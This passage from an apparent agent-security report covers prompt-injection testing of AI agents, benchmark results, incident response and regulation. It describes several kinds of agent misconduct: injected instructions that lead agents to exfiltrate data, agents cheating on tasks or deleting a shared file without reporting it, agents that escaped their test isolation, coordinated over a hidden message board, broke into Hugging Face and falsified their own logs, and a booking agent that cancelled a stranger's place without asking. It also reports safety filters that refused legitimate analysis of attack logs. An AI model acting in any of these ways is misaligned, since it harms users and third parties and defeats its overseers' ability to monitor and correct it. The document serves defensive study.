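The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now called CAISI, showed in January 2025 how much such a rate depends on the attacker. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that was then among the best at resisting hidden instructions.

The tests used AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work that researchers later used to test FIDES and CaMeL. Each scenario combines a legitimate task with a malicious one. In examples from the UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* page, a user asks the agent to summarise an article from a Slack channel and send it to a colleague, while the malicious task is to collect the messages from every channel and post them to an outside website. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

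The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They used a random sample of office tasks to develop the attacks and tested them on other office tasks, so an attack couldn't score well just by exploiting details of the practice tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, although they weren't designed for them. The model didn't change, so the whole increase came from better attacks.

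CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but this is a poor guide to risk because the tasks varied widely in both success rate and potential harm. Running a malicious program often succeeded and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing files succeeded much less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email.

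When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain. The 80% figure suggests that almost every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others the attacker only had to keep trying.

### A continuous testing programme

A company can use the same kind of scenario to test its own agent. For the human-resources agent, testers would list the places where an outsider's text can enter, such as emails from the payroll provider, and the things an attacker might want, such as salary records or a changed bank account. Each scenario needs a success criterion that software can check, such as whether any salary data reached the outgoing mail.

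The agent's reply to its user also matters. If the agent leaks a file but tells Lind about the strange instruction, the company at least has a chance to respond quickly. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the public competition in the first section, with its 272,000 attacks, tested whether contestants could hijack an agent without the user noticing. The test programme also needs ordinary leave requests, because an agent that refused every request would pass every attack test.

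Testers then need a copy of the agent with the same model, harness, instructions and tools, but with invented personnel files and a mail server that delivers nothing. They must also isolate the copy, because one that holds a real payroll key could cause a real incident. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's published report on its tests of the model, describes a milder case in which an outside tester caught the model using a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it.

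The copy should also look realistic, because some models can tell when they are in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's reviewing system found signs inside the model that it had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. The audits examined general conduct, not resistance to injection, but an agent that is more careful in tests than at work would also make injection test results too favourable. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the invented employees plausible names and histories, and by comparing the copy's traces with live ones.

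Automated attackers can generate most of the test attacks. One model writes a hidden instruction, observes what the agent does and revises the wording, thousands of times if necessary. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, sells an attacker of this kind called Shade, and OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red. But a large number of successful attacks can be misleading. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that an automated red team may find one attack thousands of times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers should group successful attacks by the trick they use before counting them.

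Human testers can find attacks that depend on how the company works. For example, a tester might know that the payroll provider sends corrections just before payday, when nobody has time to question them. Outsiders contribute attacks that staff wouldn't think of. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of the same 2026 competition, found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company with a limited budget should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models. The team can add each new attack a person finds to the automated set and rerun it after every change.

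### Results for models from 2026

Current models resist known attacks far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. For the September 2026 system card, Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their usual blocking filters on and the other models as their developers offer them to the public, so conditions differed. The comparison also predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2.

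A second test in the same system card measured how the agents held up against a stronger attacker. Gray Swan ran Shade against coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It then repeated the test with a new version of Shade that had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures below are the percentages of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column shows the percentages with Anthropic's probes in use, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

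| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. A company that chose Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 based on the first column would have picked the model that was more vulnerable in the second. The probes helped a great deal, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

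Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not an estimate of real risk. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. These are fair reasons not to take the 90.93% literally. But CAISI's 81% came from held-back tasks, so high success rates don't depend on an attacker practising on the test itself.

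Results also depend on the kind of work. When agents operated a computer through its screen, Shade made 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 across 14 scenarios and succeeded only twice, in two different scenarios. According to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts had succeeded 78.6% of the time in this setting against Opus 4.6, a model from February. The tests may have differed in detail, but a drop this large probably reflects real progress. However, Anthropic reports the stronger attacker's results only for coding, so screen-based work may look safer than it is.

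OpenAI reports separate results for direct attacks, which arrive in the chat, and indirect ones, which are hidden in content that the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means 0.01% and 2.87% succeeded. If the tests were comparable, the success rate fell by about 80% for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the main threat to the human-resources agent, since it reads outsiders' email.

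Buyers can't use these percentages to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that the developers use different tests. Independent results on a common test are more useful for choosing a model, but buyers still have to test the agents they build with it.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the human-resources agent passes 300 independent attack runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff for ruling out a rate, so the testers can rule out failure rates much above 1% but not 1% itself. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

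The next table shows how little protection such a result gives against an attacker who can keep trying. The last column assumes that the true rate equals the limit and that attempts are independent.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still compatible with them | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
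| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. If an attack used to work in 2% of runs, 50 clean runs after the fix are weak evidence that it worked, because an unfixed agent would have a 36% chance of producing them. Testers would need 149 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Test runs are rarely independent in practice, which weakens a clean result further. If the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios with 30 runs each, the testers have learned a lot about those ten scenarios but much less about others. If the runs are counted as ten observations, the result is compatible with up to 26% of all similar scenarios being vulnerable. Testers would learn more about that share by adding ten new scenarios than by doing another 300 runs of the old ones.

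Dependence between attempts can also lower an attacker's success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attempts, as in CAISI's tests, but an attacker who could choose among scenarios would avoid those.

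The most serious limit on these calculations is that they assume future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, while a criminal looks for wording that works. Opus 5's rise from 2.68% to 90.93% shows how much this can change the result. Running the old attacks more times can't solve this problem, so the testers also need better attackers, and the company needs limits on what a deceived agent can do.

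### Cheating on ordinary tasks

An agent can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages their cheating rates over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios use 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

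Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google developed both Gemini models, so rates can differ widely within one company's range. A buyer should therefore check the result for the exact model rather than rely on the developer's name.

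These results matter for security because a cheating agent misuses access that the company gave it. The human-resources agent might clear a backlog of leave requests by rejecting them all, using valid credentials and without any hidden instruction telling it to. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

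A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model resists prompt injection, which Gray Swan measures in a separate benchmark. An agent that follows its user's instructions carefully could still be deceived about which instructions came from the user. The cheating rate also doesn't predict how often an agent will misbehave in a particular company, whose tasks may allow more or fewer shortcuts.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) claims in its headline that such a model signals trouble where the stakes are higher. InternetUA cites some support for this, Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A rate of 62.8% is therefore a good reason for caution, but this evidence doesn't establish how much safer a model at 0.8% is than one at 4.1% in a high-stakes job.

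Cheating is also easy to undercount. UK AISI uses an AI model to look for it in the traces of its tests and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the model may miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its reviews of past tests, in which some agents had found solutions they weren't supposed to have. A company should make sure its test copy can't read the list of attacks or the rules for scoring them.

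### When to test again

Changes to the agent can make a test result obsolete, even when they seem minor:

| Change | Example for the human-resources agent | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model or sends some requests to another one | Every scenario |
| Instructions | A manager adds a paragraph about urgent requests | Every scenario, including ordinary leave requests |
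| Tools | The agent gains a tool that reads attachments | Scenarios in which an attachment contains the attack |
| Permissions | The agent may now change bank accounts | New scenarios in which the attacker wants a payment |
| Other agents | A payroll agent starts to share its task notes | Scenarios with both agents running together |

Model changes are sometimes hard to notice. When a filter flags a request as concerning hacking, Fable 5.1's service can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks came through the older model. A company in that position would have tested mostly Opus 4.8 while believing it was testing Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that none of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but those requests were selected by the filter and may have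 been the easier ones.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study by the security company Dreadnode in which stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating on hacking exercises from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but increased it for four models. A company therefore needs to retest its instructions when it switches models, even if they made the previous model safer.

Test results for a single agent may not hold once it works with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. If agents share a record of their work, the company should remove the cheat from that record as well as reject the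 result.

A result can also expire even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers learn new methods. In July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figure was 4.8% in September, on an updated version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios tested in July, but in September attacks succeeded in seven of 110 without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's auto mode. A company should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule as well as after changes, and add new attacks each time.

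The testing setup can change unnoticed too. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking" had let the models reason first, because the default setting of Anthropic's service had changed. Testers should save the actual settings of each run, not just the intended ones.

The human-resources agent's traces already record the versions of its model and instructions. If the test report lists the same details, along with the tools and permissions, software can compare the two every day. When the live trace shows version 15 of the instructions and the last test covered version 14, the team knows it has to test again.

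## Can an agent be stopped, and can its actions be reconstructed?

An attack that the testers missed may eventually work on the live agent, however often a company repeats its tests. The security team then has to stop the agent quickly, repair the damage and find out what happened.

### The order of a response

At 10:40 on a Tuesday, an alert shows that one copy of the human-resources agent has opened forty personnel files for a single leave request. An email with attachments is queued to go to the payroll provider.

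The on-call analyst first pauses the task. The harness or gateway should enforce the pause by refusing further tool calls, because the model would process a message telling it to stop as more text and might not obey it. Pausing is better than killing the process, which would erase the contents of its memory. Calls that have already reached another system will still finish. If the malicious email is in a shared mailbox, the other 19 copies of the agent may read it next, so the analyst pauses them too.

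The analyst has to start preserving evidence before any repair, because rebuilding a machine destroys what was on it. They copy the container's memory and disk, the unsent email, and any logs that other systems will soon delete. If data is already leaving the company, cutting the connection is more urgent than copying.

Then the analyst revokes the agent's credentials. Cancelling its login prevents it from getting new tokens, but some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. A five-minute token may therefore work for up to five more minutes, and a one-year token for months. The analyst also has to replace every key the agent could have read, including keys it was never supposed to use.

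Isolating the host means cutting all its network connections except the one the responders use. Responders also need to check shared services, because a machine with no direct internet access may still be able to reach the internet through an internal server.

The team next looks for anything the agent started elsewhere. The delegation records list the sub-agents that the harness launched, but not scripts the agent wrote for itself, so the team also looks for scheduled jobs, mail-forwarding rules, accounts and shared notes that appeared after the malicious email arrived. A note in shared memory could mislead another copy of the agent the next day, after the first copy's process has ended.

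Only then should the team undo the agent's changes, because anything still running could make them again.

### What can be undone

Some actions are easy to reverse in the company's own records but have effects that spread beyond them:

| Action | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Booking leave | Cancel the booking | Colleagues may have arranged their own holidays around it |
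| Changing a bank account | Restore the old account number | A salary may already have gone to the new account |
| Deleting a file | Restore a backup | Edits made since the backup are gone |
| Emailing salary records | Ask the recipient to delete them | Nobody can confirm that every copy is gone |
| Giving staff wrong advice | Send a correction | Somebody may already have followed the advice |

To restore a bank account number, the company needs a record of the old one, so the trace should include the values before and after each change. Otherwise, the team might have to restore the whole database from last night's backup, which would also erase everyone else's work from that day.

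Delaying some irreversible actions can give people time to cancel them. If the harness holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, an analyst has that long to cancel one that contains salary records. The delay is a small inconvenience for an agent that handles leave requests, but it would be unacceptable for one that has to answer customers immediately.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended approval points for higher-risk activities and ways to halt agents, review their actions and reverse them where necessary. Approval matters most for the actions in the table that leave something behind, because a halt or reversal may come too late.

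### Automatic stops and human approval

Most companies will need both automatic stops and human approval. An automatic stop takes effect within moments of an alert, at any hour. Human approval can prevent an action altogether, but people often miss the danger, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed.

The software should stop an agent more readily when an unnecessary stop would cost less. Suppose interrupting a leave request costs €20 in staff time and a successful attack would cost €20,000. If stopping the agent prevents all the damage, it is worthwhile as long as at least one alert in 1,000 is real. Interrupting the monthly pay run might cost €4,000 in overtime and bank charges, so at least one alert in five would have to be real. If a stop prevents only half the damage, both thresholds double.

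Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause errors. If the agent has paid 230 of 400 employees when it stops, restarting the task from the beginning could pay those 230 twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the payment system refuse repeats. Developers can also define points where the agent can stop safely, such as between two employees' payments. A partial stop is often enough. For example, the harness can block outgoing payments and email while the agent continues to read the holiday policy and answer questions.

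An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic stop could use it to halt the pay run, so the company needs a manual way to pay people.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately, without unrestricted access to the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages through an internal server that stored software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack.

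OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own account show who noticed what:

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to the tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop |
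| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion that had begun on 11 July | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
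| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside | The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in nine days after it began. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that by then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

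Monitoring had worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The responders identified the message board, but on-call staff let the tests continue. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Solving this problem required someone with clear criteria for stopping the tests and the authority to stop them, not just more alerts.

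On 5 July, OpenAI took several of the right steps when it preserved evidence, removed a shared credential and rebuilt the server. But agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server on 8 July and soon set up a new message board. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, while the tests still gave agents a reason to look for others.

The final response was slow too. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

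OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had applied to the July alert, staff would have been expected to pause the activity by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff understood that the activity was real but did not consider it serious enough to stop. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds.

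The aftermath shows why ending an agent's process may not be enough. METR found that agents had set up automatic programs to send information to the message board after the agents had finished. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every workload using the main family of models was shut down. It then found another version of the model still running and stopped it on 29 July.

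Hugging Face also had to close the flaws, rebuild machines and replace credentials. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it now alerts a responder to serious signals within minutes on any day of the week. This is a sensible change, since the break-in happened mostly over a weekend.

When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days. A company that plans to use AI in an investigation should check in advance that its chosen model will accept such material.

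### Reconstructing the break-in

Neither company could identify the culprit from its own records alone. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not which model powered it. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved inside its network. Comparing details linked the two incidents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its logs contained the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account the agents had used.

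In a later timeline, Hugging Face describes about 17,600 actions that it recovered from logs the agent had left in an outside code sandbox. An attacker that deleted its logs might have left much less evidence.

METR had far more material, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and more than 70,000 messages and files. It estimates that this covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Some activity was missing because containers had reset. METR also couldn't explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

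The agents had falsified the recorded command or result of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's report, however, states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, but the reports don't reconcile them. A second record, kept out of the agents' reach, could have helped to resolve the discrepancy.

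People could not read all the material in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR caught the model making errors and describing agents' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand. The broad findings agree with OpenAI's, but finer judgements about motive are less certain.

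The reports emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks contributed. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

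The agents were instructed to use only a specified flaw in each target, so the records support OpenAI's statement that it did not intend the break-in. The records don't establish how much responsibility OpenAI bears for setting impossible tasks, disabling safeguards or continuing after the June alert. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR has therefore not independently confirmed OpenAI's account of its own decisions.

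Outsiders can't examine these questions unless the company releases its records. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, had asked OpenAI for redacted traces and considered reading agents' logs a basic part of monitoring. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted a wiki in another incident. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story, and did not explain in its statement what it had known or when. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers.

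### The gym waiting list

A much smaller Australian case from 2026 shows how an agent can have permission to take an action it cannot undo. The fullest account is 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese report of a story by the broadcaster ABC. A man named Andrew used a personal agent, built with OpenClaw and powered by Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for a popular class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

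*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that discovered it could cancel other people's reservations in a booking system. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, then told Andrew, "So you’ve moved from #4 to #3 already."

Andrew was alarmed and asked the agent to reverse the change. The agent couldn't, because the system did check permission before adding someone to a list. The other customer would have to rejoin at the back. The agent apologised, and Andrew had it email the software provider about the flaw.

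An automatic stop after the cancellation would have come too late. Asking Andrew to approve the cancellation would probably have prevented it, judging by his reaction. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human approval in such cases, particularly when an agent deals with outside services or other users. Developers can also have the harness check, before an agent makes a change, that the agent can reverse it.

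The agent couldn't undo the change, but it had the other customer's identifier, and an administrator of the gym's booking system might have been able to restore the place. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that nobody appears to have contacted the customer. A response plan therefore needs contacts at outside services who can make repairs that the agent can't.

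The messages show what Andrew asked and what the agent reported doing. The software company would not discuss specific security matters, so the public evidence of what happened inside its system comes mainly from the agent. Responsibility is also unclear, because Andrew asked whether something was possible, the agent treated this as permission to try it, and the booking system failed to stop it. Legal experts told ABC that Australian law had not settled whether the user, the AI developer or the software company would be liable.

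### Bad advice at Meta

In a March 2026 incident at Meta, a person carried out the harmful action on an agent's advice. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without approval, according to The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, making sensitive company and user data available to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

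ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours and that Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the duration as nearly two hours and describes much of the sequence of events as alleged.

Stopping the agent after the employee had read its answer would have achieved nothing. Revoking its credentials would not have helped either, because, as Kairinos points out in *AI agents create new risks requiring continuous monitoring and oversight*, the agent needed only someone who trusted it, not privileged access. The fix was to restore the correct permissions. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have prevented the incident, but only if the engineer had noticed that the advice was wrong. A separate check on the change to data access would have offered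 better protection, since it would also catch bad advice from a colleague.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". It may be able to tell from its access logs which engineers opened the data during those two hours, but its statement doesn't establish this. The agent's lack of approval doesn't settle who was at fault, because the engineer started the agent, the agent posted bad advice, another employee acted on it, and Meta's systems allowed the change.

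In Okafor's case an agent acted under a person's login, but here a person acted on an agent's suggestion. An ordinary access log would show only the person, so the agent's part is probably missing from the records. If Meta required the record of each such change to include a link to the forum answer, an investigator could find the agent's part without having to ask the employee.

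## What do official bodies ask for, and how far have organisations got?

Official guidance already includes much of what would have helped in these incidents, such as human approval for serious actions and logs that agents can't alter. But most of this guidance is voluntary, and the European Union's logging rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Surveys suggest that many organisations haven't decided who is responsible for monitoring their agents, although most of the surveys come from companies that sell monitoring.

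### The Five Eyes recommendations

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies contains a long list of monitoring recommendations. Some would apply to any important system, such as keeping comprehensive logs, raising alerts when behaviour departs from a baseline and carrying out regular penetration tests. Others are more specific to agents, and the human-resources agent shows what they would mean in practice:

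| Recommendation | What it could mean for the human-resources agent |
|---|---|
| Compare what an agent says it intends with what it does | The agent reports that it is booking leave, and a monitor checks that it isn't also opening salary files |
| Compare its current goal with the approved one before it acts | The harness holds a leave request that has turned into a search for salary records |
| Log changes to identities and privileges | An alert appears when the agent gains permission to change bank accounts |
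| Use several independent monitors that check one another | Software compares the agent's trace with the mail server's log |
| Record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved | The trace includes the payroll provider's email as well as the files the agent opened |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves them | An employee can't have the agent erase its own record |

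The agencies also want people, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples of such actions include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

The list is sensible, but it sets no measurable targets, such as what share of its agents' actions a company should be able to see, how long to keep the logs or how many false alarms to accept. The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, much of them repetitive, which makes useful signals harder to find. They also write that weaknesses in current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

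Their simplest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They add that an organisation should first consider whether it could simplify a repetitive task or stop doing it. Like the procurement agent, the human-resources agent would fail the low-risk, non-sensitive test, because it reads personnel files and emails personal data to another company. An agent that only answered questions about the holiday policy would probably pass.

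Many organisations already use agents for more than low-risk tasks. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend extending an agent's access and autonomy in stages, so they evidently expect some agents to move beyond the simplest tasks. The low-risk rule makes most sense as a starting point while standards and tests mature, and it is good advice for a company that can't yet trace what its agents do.

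### NIST's control overlays

NIST is working on more specific guidance. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must draw on, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. The catalogue already calls for audit records that identify who was involved in an event. An overlay for agents could specify that these records identify the agent, the person it acts for and any agents in between.

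NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists five planned overlays. One covers single agents and another covers systems of several agents. The other three cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI and the developers of AI systems.

NIST has not yet published either agent overlay, even as a draft. When it updated the page on 20 October 2026, the page listed only one draft, an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST had prepared the outline for a January workshop, as a step towards a first public draft. The concept paper for the whole project dates from August 2025.

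The October update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS, after a September executive order told agencies to write "SI" instead of "AI". NIST did not alter its earlier documents, so a search for the project's documents needs both names.

For now, agencies and any private companies that use the catalogue have to work out for themselves how each control applies to their agents. NIST's separate project on agent identity is still collecting comments, so it can't yet provide guidance on this.

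### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and decisions about promotion or dismissal. Annex I covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. A human-resources agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that only books leave may not be.

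The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than personal activity. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

Under the EU AI Act provision reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, providers must build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and must support later monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act sets these purposes without prescribing a format or particular fields, though Article 12 does list minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such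 as recognising faces at a distance.

This flexibility lets the rules cover many kinds of system, but it leaves the hardest decisions to companies. For example, a log could arguably serve the Act's purposes and still omit the email that deceived an agent. Help Net Security also warns that a regulator may ask for proof that nobody has changed a log, which is why append-only storage is useful.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, again only for logs they control. If a supplier hosts an agent and keeps its traces, the customer may have little to retain. The contract should set out how the customer can get those records after an incident.

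Six months is a modest minimum for keeping logs. In the Drift case, attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account about five months before they began exporting customers' data. If the investigation had started a few weeks later, the earliest records of the intrusion could already have been deleted under a six-month limit.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. The people overseeing it must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

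None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because the technical standards and the national bodies needed to apply them were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and set these dates:

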